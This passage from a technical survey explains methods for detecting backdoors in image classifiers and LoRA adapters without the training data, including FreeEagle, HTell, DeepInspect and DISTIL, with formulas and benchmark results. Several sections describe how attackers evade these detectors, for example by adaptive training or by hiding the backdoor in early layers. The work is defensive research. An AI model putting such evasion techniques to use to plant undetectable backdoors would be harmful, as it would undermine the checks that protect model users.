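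Training shadow models makes more sense for someone who has to screen many models that perform the same task. MNTD took about 14 hours to prepare for one set of handwritten-digit classifiers, and then less than three milliseconds to check each model. A repository operator would have to repeat the preparation for every task, and possibly for every architecture.

Hussein and colleagues suggest obtaining labelled models from a trusted source, such as TrojAI, a US government research programme that publishes collections of clean and backdoored models. The defender then needs no images, but the models still have to suit the suspect model's task. Pixel statistics always have 33 channels, so a detector could in principle accept signatures from a model with a different number of classes, though Hussein and colleagues did not test this.

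The data for shadow models need not come from the original source. When Xu, Wang and colleagues replaced their CIFAR-10 images with images from ten similar TinyImageNet classes, MNTD's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for patches and from 0.95 to 0.94 for blended triggers. For handwritten digits, a different collection worked almost as well as the original. The shadow models can also be much less accurate than the suspect model. For CIFAR-10, they classified 39% of images correctly, compared with 61% for the models under test.

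A defender who trains only clean shadow models doesn't have to guess what attacks look like, but this approach was unreliable. Xu, Wang and colleagues tested a version of MNTD that flags any model unlike its clean examples. Its AUROC was almost 1 for blended triggers in electricity records, but no better than chance for blended triggers in handwritten digits and for trigger phrases in film reviews.

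The same question applies to detectors that use no images even during the check. Yu, Fang and colleagues describe their method, DFBScanner, as data-free because it reads only the weights and biases of a classifier's final layer. It calculates up to 62 indicators for each class, such as the average weight, the bias and how far the class's weights differ from those of other classes. It then compares the scores with the average for clean models. On the benchmark that they also used to test DF-TND and MM-BD, it detected 97.2% of the backdoored models with a false positive rate of 0.95%, and took about a millisecond per model. On the full collection of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the detection rate was the same but the false positive rate rose to 4.2%. Yu, Fang and colleagues chose the indicators and thresholds using another 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, which they trained themselves.

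*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies a linear classifier directly to the models' weights, using the 1,000 weights that best separate labelled clean models from backdoored ones. This works most easily when all the models started from the same pre-trained network. In models trained from random weights, the hidden neurons end up in an arbitrary order, so neurons in the same position in two models may have different functions. Sorting the weights by size helps, because the sorted list doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. TRIGS avoids this problem by comparing input images, in which a given position means the same thing for every model. However, all the vision transformers in its tests began from the same weights, so it has not been shown to detect backdoors in vision transformers without a common starting point.

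A classifier can also detect backdoored models without it being clear what distinguishes them from clean ones. In one TrojAI collection, Huster and colleagues found that the overall size of the weights overlapped heavily between clean and backdoored models, but a classifier trained on the size of the weights in each layer was 64% accurate on new models. They had no strong explanation for why these features worked. If the clean and backdoored shadow models differ in some incidental aspect of training, a detector may learn that difference instead of anything related to a trigger.

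Researchers have applied the same approach to adapters for language models, which are small sets of weights added to a model to suit it to a task. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarises each adapter in 20 statistics and classifies these with logistic regression. The classifier made no errors on new adapters for three model families. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced another detector of this type, together with a collection of clean and backdoored adapters for training it. Both detectors need only an adapter's weights to check it, but training them again requires labelled examples.

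An attacker who obtains the trained detector can train a backdoored model to evade it. Xu, Wang and colleagues simulated this by adding MNTD's score to the training objective of a backdoored model. The resulting models always evaded detection, with almost no loss of accuracy or attack success. As a countermeasure, the researchers gave the detector's classifier new random weights that the attacker could not know, and adjusted only the queries. The AUROC against such attackers was then between 0.76 and 0.97, depending on the task. Kolouri and colleagues also found that an attacker with full access could bypass their detector. Hussein and colleagues did not test TRIGS against an attacker who knows about it.

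### TrojanInterpret and blended triggers

Pilipenko, Nutfullin and colleagues (2023), in *TrojanInterpret*, also use maximised and minimised images, but as test inputs and not as signatures. Their method relies on saliency maps, which show how strongly a small change in each pixel would alter a class's score. It has four steps:

1. Take a sample of clean images and one backdoored model. Adjust one copy of each image to raise its class score and another to lower it.
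2. Add random patches and overlays to the original and adjusted images.
3. Compute saliency maps of these images for every labelled model, keep the highest values, and summarise them in histograms.
4. Train a classifier on the histograms to recognise backdoored models.

The method therefore needs clean images as well as labelled models. The overlays are random and do not reproduce the attacker's trigger, but Pilipenko and colleagues found that these helped separate clean models from those with blended triggers. Their account of the experiments differs somewhat from these steps. They mention only minimised images and describe the measurements as the highest values from the model's last layer.

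They tested the method on models from a 2022 competition, whose organisers had deliberately made the backdoors hard to detect. AUROC averaged 0.84 for blended triggers and varied little between the four datasets. For patches, they report an average of 0.57, but the figures for the individual datasets range from 0.53 to 0.68 and average 0.59.

Pilipenko and colleagues attribute the poor result on patches to their small area, since a few unusual pixels hardly change a histogram of the whole image. TRIGS calculates statistics separately at each position, so a patch can stand out even if the rest of the image looks normal. This may explain why TRIGS handles patches better, but the two methods were tested on different models, and TRIGS has no results for blended triggers.

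The results for blended triggers are also inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, Pilipenko and colleagues report an accuracy of 98% but an AUROC of only 0.80. The competition's collection has two clean models for every one with a blended trigger. At that ratio, a score that classifies 98% of the models correctly at some threshold must have an AUROC of at least 0.94, so the two figures cannot both describe the same scores. This makes it hard to judge how well the method works, even on the triggers it suits best.

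## Searching hidden layers instead of images

DF-TND, MM-BD and TRIGS all adjust pixels, so their searches have to work back through the whole network. They work best when a simple pixel pattern sets off the backdoor, and less well when the trigger is a photo filter or affects only one class. A defender who has the weights can instead split the network in two and adjust the activations that an image would have produced at the split. *FreeEagle*, which Chong Fu and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2023, introduced a detector that works this way.

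### Cutting the network in two

The layers before the cut form the feature extractor, which turns an image into features, including any features of the trigger. The layers after it form the classifier part, which weighs those features and picks a class. In a backdoored network, the trigger's features must outweigh those of the source classes, the classes on which the trigger works. Fu and colleagues argue that training achieves this partly by weakening the influence of the source classes' features. If so, even without the trigger, the network should give the target class a slightly higher probability than other wrong classes when the input is from a source class, perhaps 0.01 instead of 0.00001.

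Real photographs vary too much in quality to show this reliably, and the defender has none anyway. FreeEagle therefore creates an artificial hidden representation for each class. Let g be the classifier part and z a set of activations at the cut. For class c, the search looks for the z that minimises

CE(g(z), c) + 0.005 · ‖z‖₂

where CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that g gives to class c. Minimising it makes that probability as high as possible, and the L2 penalty keeps the activations small. Many layers end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. If the cut follows one, the search also resets any negative entry of z to zero after each step, because no image could produce it. This is ordinary activation maximisation with a hidden layer in place of the image.

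For networks of up to 30 layers, Fu and colleagues recommend cutting near the middle, for example at the 8th layer of VGG-16. For deeper networks such as ResNet-50, they cut at about the 10th layer. An earlier cut may leave too few layers before it to extract the trigger's features, while a later one gives an attacker more room there to hide the backdoor.

### From links between classes to a score

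The rest of the method turns these representations into a single number:

1. Run the search twice for each class and average the two results.
2. Pass each class's average through the classifier part and record the probabilities in a table, with one row for each representation and one column for each predicted class.
3. Set the diagonal to zero, since every representation naturally favours its own class.
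4. Average each column. The result for class c measures how far the other classes lean towards c.
5. Compute A = (largest average − Q₃) / (Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles of the column averages.

A backdoor's target class should have an unusually high column average and so produce a large A. But a class's representation also raises the probability of similar classes. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, for instance, the representation of a dog raises the probability of "cat". A weak backdoor may then add one more moderately high column, which makes the highest column stand out less and lowers A.

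The table shows three invented ten-class models. The units don't matter, because multiplying all the averages by the same number leaves A unchanged.

| Model | Column averages | A | Distance of A from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, with two similar classes | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Strong backdoor | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 20 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Weak backdoor | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

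Fu and colleagues therefore measure the distance between A and a constant that approximates A's value in clean models. They set the constant to 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale. They classify a model as backdoored if this distance exceeds a threshold.

This correction can cause false positives. A can't be negative, so for colour images a weak backdoor can move A at most 1 below the constant. To catch any such model, the threshold has to be below 1, and the detector will then also flag every clean model with an A above 2. A defender with a single suspect model can't check the constant or the threshold, just as they can't check DF-TND's threshold.

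### Why a hidden start covers more triggers

FreeEagle builds the features of an ordinary class and measures how strongly the later layers favour another class, so it doesn't have to reproduce the trigger. Whether the attacker used a patch, an overlay or a filter should therefore matter less, because the earlier layers have already turned the trigger into feature values at the point where FreeEagle splits the network.

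Source-specific backdoors also become easier to find, because FreeEagle doesn't look for one pattern that works on every image. Its table has a separate entry for each pair of classes, including the pair that the backdoor links. But averaging the columns dilutes this signal. If a model has 43 classes and the backdoor has one source class, the linked pair is only one of the 43 entries in the target's column.

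### Results by type of attack

Fu and colleagues tested FreeEagle on the same models as DF-TND and set its threshold the same way. Each cell gives the share of backdoored models detected, followed by the false positive rate.

| Dataset and network | Patch | Blended | Filter | Patch, source-specific | Blended, source-specific | Filter, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs, GoogLeNet | 99% / 3% | 99% / 4% | 100% / 3% | 89% / 3% | 76% / 4% | 84% / 5% |
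| ImageNet (20 classes), ResNet-50 | 99% / 4% | 86% / 3% | 99% / 2% | 74% / 3% | 73% / 4% | 78% / 5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 98% / 3% | 73% / 4% | 85% / 4% | 71% / 5% | 72% / 5% | 74% / 4% |
| Handwritten digits, small 7-layer network | 97% / 3% | 81% / 5% | 79% / 1% | 78% / 3% | 70% / 4% | 72% / 3% |

FreeEagle's advantage over earlier methods is clearest for source-specific triggers. Neural Cleanse, which had the full training set, detected every traffic-sign model backdoored with an ordinary patch but only 21% of those with a source-specific patch. FreeEagle also detected 62% of models with the green meadow trigger and 86% of those with a trigger that mixes two classes' features, both at a false positive rate of 5%. DF-TND had always missed these two triggers.

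Ordinary patches were generally easier to detect than overlays. Fu and colleagues suggest that a patch affects few neurons in the later layers, so each one has to learn a stronger link to the target class. They also found that detection improved with the number of classes, because an outlier is easier to recognise among 43 values than among ten.

The figures in the table are optimistic because each cell has its own threshold, chosen on models with the same kind of attack, and a defender doesn't know the attack. With one threshold for the whole collection, FreeEagle caught 65% of the backdoored models at a false positive rate of 4%. DF-TND caught 11%, and the best competitor that used clean data caught 33%.

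FreeEagle did much worse in later tests. On the two overlapping benchmarks from 2026, Yu, Fang and colleagues report a detection rate of 37.9% and a false positive rate of 12.4%, while Yu, Yin and colleagues report 35.0% and 12.5%. FreeEagle caught only 7 of the 20 digit classifiers with simple patches, compared with 97% in the original experiments, so subtle attacks don't fully explain the drop. Those 20 networks were even smaller than the original 7-layer one, which leaves few layers on either side of a cut. Fu and colleagues warn that FreeEagle separates backdoored models from clean ones less well if the attacker trains without data augmentation, such as random cropping and flipping.

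BARBIE, a later detector that also reconstructs hidden features, flagged 88% of backdoored models in the 2026 benchmarks but also 59% of clean ones. *Checkerboard* (2026), which introduced a clean-label attack, tested BARBIE on 20 backdoored and 200 clean CIFAR-10 models. BARBIE detected 2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 7.3% of the clean ones. The target class's score was within the normal range for clean models, so the attack worked without making that class dominate the hidden features.

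### Hiding a backdoor from a hidden-layer search

An attacker who knows about FreeEagle can try to keep the backdoor out of the classifier part. Fu and colleagues simulated this by training the feature extractor to give triggered images the same features as real images of the target class. They then froze the extractor and trained the remaining layers on clean data only.

FreeEagle's detection rate fell to 43% when the attacker confined the backdoor to the layers of VGG-16 before the 8th, where FreeEagle splits the network. It was 76% when the attacker used the layers before the 14th. But confining a backdoor to early layers was hard. On traffic signs, an attack confined to the layers before the 10th succeeded only about 5% of the time. At least with this training method, the attacker therefore had to choose between a backdoor that worked and one that FreeEagle missed.

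### Feeding random vectors to the final layers

FreeEagle took between 18 seconds and 18 minutes per model in the original tests because each class needs its own search. HTell, a detector by Yu, Yin and colleagues, avoids this search by feeding random vectors directly into the network's head, which is the last block of layers and often a single linear layer.

They expect a backdoor to enlarge the region of hidden space that the head assigns to the target class. In a linear head, class i has the logit wᵢ · h + bᵢ, where h is the vector of hidden features, wᵢ holds the class's weights and bᵢ is its bias. Suppose the trigger changes the features from h to h + δ. For the target t to beat another class j, the extra amount

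(w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j)

must overcome the true class's lead on the unaltered image. Training can achieve this by enlarging the target's weights, changing a few of them or raising its bias. Any of these changes may also draw unrelated vectors towards the target.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Pass 32 images of random noise through the network and note the range of activations that reach the head.
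2. Draw random vectors to match. If the activations are never negative, each entry comes from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If they have both signs, each entry comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of at least a third of the largest activation observed.
3. Feed the vectors to the head and average the probability that each class receives.
4. Flag the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold, and name that class as the target.

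For one architecture, PreActResNet18, HTell replaces the average in step 3 with the square root of the summed squares, which gives more weight to occasional strong responses.

For a head with one linear layer, a defender can use the final layer's weights and biases to calculate anything the random vectors would show. An entry drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, so a class's average logit is its bias plus half the sum of its weights. If the entries are normally distributed with mean 0, the average logit is the bias, and the size of the weights determines how widely the logit varies.

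This helps explain why HTell performs about as well as DFBScanner, which reads those weights directly. HTell caught 99.0% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.1% of 426 clean ones. It took 13 milliseconds per model on a graphics card and 83 on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer. A simpler detector, DQ, uses only each class's average final-layer weight. On the smaller benchmark used to compare the methods, it caught 58% of the backdoored models and flagged 16% of the clean ones. Yu, Fang and colleagues show why one statistic isn't enough. In a ResNet18 with a blended trigger, for example, training had raised the target class's bias but left its average weight looking normal.

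HTell also detected all 64 models with a DFBA backdoor and flagged none of the 64 clean ones. MM-BD had almost always missed DFBA, which is a weight-editing attack. Against two patch attacks designed to hide in the network's features, HTell detected 87 of 88 models and identified the right target each time.

Like FreeEagle, HTell needs reference models to set its threshold. Yu, Yin and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the threshold, the statistic and the distribution from which vectors are drawn for each architecture. On ResNet18, switching from uniform to normally distributed vectors reduced detection from 99% to 81% and raised false positives from 1% to 8%. Thresholds also vary between tasks. In one experiment they were 0.179 for a task with ten classes and 0.081 for one with 43, while an even spread across classes would give averages of 0.1 and 0.023.

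The operator of a large repository may not need a threshold if they can rank similar models and inspect the most suspicious first. In simulated collections of 100 clean and ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models, HTell's ranking had an average precision between 91% and 100%, depending on the architecture. Average precision is 100% when every backdoored model ranks ahead of every clean one.

Clean-label and all-to-all attacks may not produce one dominant class, so for these Yu, Yin and colleagues compare the whole pattern of average responses with that of known clean models. In the clean-label tests, this version detected 86 of 88 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3 of 30 clean ones. In the all-to-all tests, it detected 693 of 700 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean ones.

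HTell's main weakness is that an attacker can easily evade it by training a clean model, freezing its head and then planting the backdoor in the earlier layers. Against such models, HTell's detection rate fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on traffic signs, while the models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Feeding the vectors in one block earlier restored detection to about 90%, but an attacker could presumably freeze that block too. Fu and colleagues found that a backdoor stops working if it is hidden in early enough layers, but nobody has shown where that limit lies for HTell.

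### The trigger as a direction in a transformer

FreeEagle and HTell both assume that very different triggers end up as similar changes inside the network. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on models with known triggers. A vision transformer keeps one vector for each image tile, and every layer adds its output to these vectors. Another vector, the class token, collects information from the tiles and determines the classification.

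For each layer, the researchers recorded the activations for a set of clean images and for the same images with the trigger. They defined the trigger direction r as the average difference between the two. Then they intervened in 33 backdoored models with attack success rates of at least 90%:

- Adding r to the activations of clean images at one well-chosen layer sent 94% of them to the target class, although the images contained no trigger.
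- Subtracting r from the activations of triggered images restored the correct label for 54% of them.
- Removing r from the weights reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

For the third intervention, they scaled r to length 1 and replaced each matrix W that adds to the vectors with W − r rᵀW. The subtracted term is the part of the matrix's output that points along r, so the new matrix adds nothing in that direction. Blended triggers on CIFAR-100 were the exception, and one such backdoor still worked 54% of the time.

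These interventions are good evidence that the direction drives the backdoor, because changing it changes the model's behaviour. But a defender can't use them to find the direction, since computing r requires the trigger. They also concern transformers, whereas Fu and colleagues tested FreeEagle only on convolutional networks.

Different triggers reach the class token at different depths. With a fixed patch or overlay, each tile contains a different part of the pattern, so the network has to recognise the parts separately and combine them later. Adding the direction to all tiles works from the earliest layers, but adding it to the class token alone works only in later layers. Faint distributed triggers, such as WaNet's slight warp or BPP's reduced colours, leave similar traces in every tile. The network can recognise them in each tile independently, and the information reaches the class token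 sooner.

Small adversarial changes to clean images also shifted the model's activations along the trigger direction for some attacks but not others. Karayalçin and colleagues used a gradient search to alter each pixel by at most 8/255 until the model misclassified the image. On a CIFAR-100 model with a BPP backdoor, 41% of the altered images landed in the target class. For these images, the change in the class token after the sixth layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with r, where 1 means the same direction. For a patch backdoor, the equivalent figures were 8% and 0.05. A search limited to faint changes can therefore activate the mechanism of a faint trigger but miss that of a visible patch.

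### Checking the weights alone

The early arrival of distributed triggers suggested a test that needs neither images nor the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues look for early layers whose output already points strongly towards one class. Let cᵢ be the final classifier's weights for class i. For each weight matrix W that adds to the vectors in the first few layers, they compute the absolute values of cᵢᵀW and add up those above a threshold t. The total is the class's score sᵢ. They then calculate

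Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(standard deviation of all scores except s_top, t)

and flag the model if Z is above 3. The t in the denominator prevents division by zero when only one class has a score above 0.

The test takes about a minute per model. It easily detected WaNet and BPP, gave borderline results for SSBA, another faint trigger that varies between images, and failed to detect patches. This is almost the reverse of Neural Cleanse, which is strongest on patches, so a defender who has clean images could use the two together. The paper's main results are Z-scores for many combinations of t and the number of layers. They include no false positive rate for clean models, and a defender wouldn't know which combination to use. Karayalçin and colleagues also expect that an attacker who controls training could evade the test fairly easily.

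No single internal check is likely to be enough. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the traces that ten attacks leave in images, hidden features and weights. One measure is an upper limit on how strongly any channel of a convolutional network can amplify its input. On CIFAR-10, a clean ResNet18 scored 6.1, one with an ordinary patch backdoor scored only slightly higher at 6.6, and one with DFBA scored 17.8. A model backdoored with Grond, a clean-label attack designed to leave little trace in the weights, scored 3.6, yet the attack succeeded 93% of the time. A defender looking for unusually high values would therefore have judged the Grond model safer than the clean one.

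Tajalli and colleagues also found that WaNet and BPP barely alter the image but leave moderate to large traces in the weights. Attacks designed to blend into the hidden features tended to leave larger traces elsewhere. None of the ten attacks left consistently faint traces in all three places: the image, the hidden features and the weights. However, most of these measurements require the trigger, so they show where a trace exists but not whether a defender without data could find it.

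### A verdict without an image

An image search at least attempts to produce a candidate trigger, but these methods do not. FreeEagle's search returns a list of activations, HTell returns average probabilities and the weight check returns scores. A defender cannot recognise a trigger such as a yellow square from these outputs and, as with MM-BD, has nothing to test on photographs or use in a repair.

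A hidden representation may not correspond to a possible input. FreeEagle rules out negative activations after a ReLU, but most combinations of positive values may still be impossible for any image to produce. HTell's random vectors have the same problem. An unusual response to these vectors, like a large margin in MM-BD, shows only that the model is biased towards a class, not that someone planted a backdoor.

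A defender can use FreeEagle's table, unlike HTell or the weight check, to identify a possible source class as well as a target. If the defender later obtained a few images, they would know which ones to test first.

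## Producing candidate triggers that people can inspect

A defender needs more than a score to understand or repair a flagged model. Trigger inversion is meant to produce a pattern that people can look at, add to other images and use in retraining. The patterns that Wang, Zhang and colleagues recovered with DF-TND sometimes had the outline of the real trigger, but a plain search over pixels often produces something closer to random noise.

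### Why a pixel search finds noise

Tiny changes spread over many pixels, called adversarial perturbations, can mislead almost any image classifier, with or without a backdoor. A pixel search can return any change that raises the target class's score, and an adversarial perturbation raises it as well as a trigger does.

Faint noise across an image can raise the target's margin more than the trigger does. Suppose a linear classifier takes 32×32 colour images, which have 3,072 values each. It gives the 27 values under a 3×3 trigger patch a weight of 0.1 each in the target's margin, and every other value a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing the whole patch from 0 to 1 raises the margin by 2.7. Changing each of the other 3,045 values by 0.1, up or down to match the sign of its weight, raises it by about 3.0. The same noise would work equally well on a clean classifier with the same small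 weights.

Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues point out in *DISTIL* that such patterns can't separate backdoored models from clean ones. If the attacker used adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist these perturbations, the search may even find a pattern that fools a clean model more than the backdoored one.

Constraining the search makes it less likely to return noise. The sparsity and total variation penalties described earlier do this, and later methods add other constraints. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes TopoTrigger, which penalises patterns for having many disconnected pieces. TopoTrigger also repeats the search with a term that rewards new shapes and colours, so that the defender gets several different candidates. ODSCAN, a method for object detectors, allows only polygons.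 Penalising disconnected pieces and allowing only polygons both suit patches, but would hinder a search for an overlay or a photo filter.

An attacker can also target the search directly. Reese and colleagues report that a technique called GRASP defeated gradient-based inversion by changing how quickly the model's output varies around inputs that contain the trigger.

### Generating triggers from substitute images

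Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, tried to do without the clean images that Neural Cleanse needs. Their method has three steps:

1. Create substitute images by model inversion, which reconstructs typical inputs from a trained model. For each class t, gradient descent looks for an image x that minimises 1 − f_t(x), where f_t is the probability of class t. An optional term can add other constraints on the image. This is activation maximisation applied to a probability.
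2. Train a second network, the generator G, which takes random noise z and a class t and produces a trigger G(z, t). The suspect model stays fixed.
3. Compare the sizes of the triggers for all the classes, and flag any class whose trigger is unusually small.

The generator's training objective is a weighted sum of three losses. The first is small when the suspect model assigns x + G(z, t) to class t. The second is meant to stop the model from telling the triggered image apart from the original. The third is

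max(0, ‖G(z, t)‖₁ − threshold)

which costs nothing until the trigger exceeds a chosen size. Chen, Fu and colleagues set the weights so that the triggers work at least 95% of the time.

The outlier test resembles the one in Neural Cleanse and uses the same cutoff of 2, but it measures the spread using only the classes below the median, since only a small trigger is suspicious. The five backdoored models had indices between 3.2 and 6.9, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. Chen, Fu and colleagues justify the cutoff by assuming that sizes are normally distributed, but then about 60 of the 2,622 classes in a clean face-recognition model should have exceeded it. The sizes must not have been normally distributed, so the stated error rate of 5% is unreliable.

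They also ran Neural Cleanse on the same substitute images. On traffic signs, it missed square triggers of 2×2, 12×12 and 16×16 pixels, while DeepInspect caught every size tested. When one trigger sent digits to a random choice of three or five target classes, DeepInspect still detected the backdoor. It failed with seven targets, when most of the ten classes were no longer clean.

DeepInspect uses a single generator for all classes, which saves time on large models. It was slower than Neural Cleanse on digits and traffic signs, but 5.3 times faster on a model with 1,000 classes and 9.7 times faster on the face models. *TAD* (2021) still describes its running time as very long. Chen, Fu and colleagues call the method black-box because it uses only the model's confidence scores. But training a generator through a fixed network normally requires that network's gradients, so a defender without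 the weights would have to estimate the gradients from many queries.

The generated triggers were good enough to repair the models. Chen, Fu and colleagues added them to some of the substitute images, kept the correct labels and retrained each model for ten passes, using no real images. The attack success rate fell from at least 97% to between 7% and 10%, and accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. However, they measured the size and effect of the triggers, and nothing in the training objective favours a pattern that a person would recognise.

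### The smallest pattern for each neuron

Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, suggested searching one hidden neuron at a time. For a neuron with activation f(x), the search starts from a blank image and minimises

0.01 · ‖x‖₁ − f(x)²

The first term keeps the pattern small, and the second makes the neuron respond strongly. A neuron that detects a small trigger should need only a small pattern to activate it, whereas an ordinary neuron should need a larger one. The size of the pattern would then identify the suspicious neuron, and the pattern itself would show the trigger.

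Tang and colleagues make the proposal briefly in a paper about an attack, which attaches a separate 32-neuron network to an already trained classifier. The added network recognises 4,368 different black-and-white patterns in one 4×4-pixel area, enough to give each of 1,000 ImageNet classes its own trigger. Neural Cleanse failed to detect the attack. Their preliminary evidence for the neuron search is one picture, in which the pattern found for a neuron in the added network appears where the trigger belongs.

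That result is less impressive than it looks because the added network receives only those 16 pixels. No other part of the image can affect its neurons, so any gradient search would find the correct pixels. In an ordinary poisoned network, neurons in the later layers respond to much larger areas of the image. Tang and colleagues left further tests to future work.

### Pruning the network before the search

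In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) pruned the network before searching for a trigger, removing its smaller weights so that the search had fewer ordinary features to exploit. They found that a backdoor survives pruning much better than the network's normal abilities do.

The procedure trains the network on the possibly poisoned data, removes the 20% of remaining weights closest to zero, resets the others to their initial values and trains again. After the last round, the weights keep their trained values. In one CIFAR-10 network, extreme pruning cut accuracy on clean images to 11.4%, barely above chance, but the trigger still worked 94.5% of the time.

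To choose the right degree of pruning without knowing the trigger, they take each pruned network φ₁ and a copy φ₂ trained for ten more steps. They then mix the two sets of weights in every proportion α between 0 and 1, measure the training error E of each mixture, and compute

S = max over α of E(αφ₁ + (1 − α)φ₂) − (E(φ₁) + E(φ₂)) / 2

S is near zero if the error stays level along the path between the two networks. In the experiments, the pruned network with the highest S had lost most of its ordinary accuracy while keeping a strong backdoor.

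They then search this network for a mask and pattern, much as in Neural Cleanse, but add the pattern to 100 images of random noise instead of photographs. The table shows how often the recovered triggers worked.

| Planted trigger and network | Search on the full network | Search on the pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Grey square, ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | 71.4% | 91.2% |
| Colour patch, ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | 48.0% | 99.6% |
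| Clean-label attack, ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | 9.6% | 99.8% |
| Colour patch, VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 33.6% | 100% |

On Restricted ImageNet, the search identified the wrong target class on the full network, and pruning corrected this. In the pictures that Chen, Zhang and colleagues show, the patterns recovered after pruning were also smaller and more compact.

The method needs no clean images, but it does need the original, possibly poisoned, training set, because each round of pruning retrains the network on it. One of the backdoors stood out at 99.97% sparsity, which takes about 36 rounds to reach if each round removes 20% of the remaining weights. A company that trained a model on unvetted data could do this before releasing the model, but someone who has only the weights could not.

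### Guiding a diffusion model with the suspect classifier

DISTIL, which Mirzaei and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, restricts the search to images that a diffusion model can produce. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. It generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. At each step, it predicts the mean μ and covariance Σ of a normal distribution, then draws the next, slightly cleaner image from that distribution.

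DISTIL shifts the mean towards images that the suspect classifier moves from a source class to a target class:

new mean = μ + Σ ∇ log [ f(target | x) / f(source | x) ] + λ₁ η

Here x is the current noisy image, f gives the classifier's probabilities and ∇ is the gradient with respect to x. The log of the ratio of two softmax probabilities is the difference between their logits, so the guidance term raises the target class's logit relative to the source class's.

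The last term adds random noise η, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and scaled by λ₁. An adversarial perturbation often stops working after a small disturbance, while a real trigger should be sturdier, so the noise steers the search away from fragile solutions. (The paper's text describes adding this noise to the classifier's input, whereas the formula adds it to the mean.)

The full procedure is:

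1. Choose a source class and a target class, and start from an image of pure noise.
2. Run 50 denoising steps with the shifted mean.
3. Keep the final image as a candidate trigger if the classifier gives the target class a probability of at least λ₂, for example 0.95. Otherwise start again, up to five times.
4. Add the candidate to held-out images of the source class. Its score is the average probability of the target class minus the average probability of the source class.
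5. Repeat for every pair of classes. The highest score becomes the model's score, and the target class of that pair is the suspected target of the backdoor.

A score near 1 means that the candidate sends almost every source image to the target class with high confidence. The number of source-target pairs to try grows from 90 with ten classes to 39,800 with 200. A faster version tries only one source class per target, the one whose average internal features differ most from the target's. Accuracy falls by 2 to 6 percentage points in the results that Mirzaei and colleagues report, although they say the faster version doesn't sacrifice accuracy.

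The evaluation of DISTIL used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, together with 100 clean models. Across 11 attacks and three datasets, DISTIL classified an average of 88.5% of models correctly, compared with 81.3% for the best competitor, an inversion method called BTI-DBF. On CIFAR-10, DISTIL was 94.9% accurate for simple patches, 93.4% for blended overlays and 93.2% for input-dependent triggers. In all three datasets, BTI-DBF was ahead by 1 to 4 percentage points on the clean-label attack LC, while DISTIL was ahead by 11 to 12 points on SIG, another clean-label attack.

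The results on the TrojAI collections are closer. The table gives the accuracy of four methods and of a version of DISTIL that searches over pixels instead of using a diffusion model.

| TrojAI round | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD | K-Arm | DISTIL | DISTIL's objective, pixel search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.1% | 80.5% | 91.3% | 83.1% | 74.5% |
| 1 | 72.1% | 71.5% | 90.0% | 82.9% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 63.0% | 55.8% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 65.2% |
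| 3 | 61.4% | 52.6% | 82.0% | 78.4% | 64.9% |
| 4 | 58.6% | 54.1% | 79.3% | 84.6% | 60.5% |
| 11 | 52.9% | 51.3% | 61.7% | 80.4% | 57.4% |

K-Arm, which concentrates on the classes whose triggers shrink fastest, scored higher than DISTIL in three of the six rounds. It averaged 80.1% against DISTIL's 81.5%, and most of that gap comes from the last round. K-Arm assumes that the trigger is compact, which suits these rounds because most of their triggers are patches.

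The last column is the best evidence that restricting the search helps. The pixel version also had clean images to guide its search, and DISTIL with the same help scored between 82% and 86% in every round. Removing the added noise had a much smaller effect, lowering scores by 1 to 4 points.

Mirzaei and colleagues chose DISTIL's settings using TrojAI's labelled training models. With fixed settings that didn't need those models, accuracy was between 73% and 81%, which is a fairer guide to what a defender with one suspect model could expect. DISTIL was less accurate on object detectors, classifying 63.7% of them correctly, but no other method exceeded 54.3%.

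### Does a pretrained diffusion model bring data back in?

Mirzaei and colleagues call DISTIL data-free because its search uses none of the suspect model's training data. But the search does draw on what their default diffusion model learned from about 64 million images about what ordinary pictures look like. In effect, the defender uses this general knowledge in place of a small set of relevant images.

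That replacement can be reasonable, because anyone can download a diffusion model, whereas the images used to train a suspect classifier may be private. The size of the diffusion model's training set does not seem critical, but the content does matter. On the TrojAI rounds, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet lowered accuracy by at most 4 points, while one trained on LSUN, another public image collection, lowered it by 3 to 9 points. For medical scans or radar images, a defender might not find a suitable diffusion model at all.

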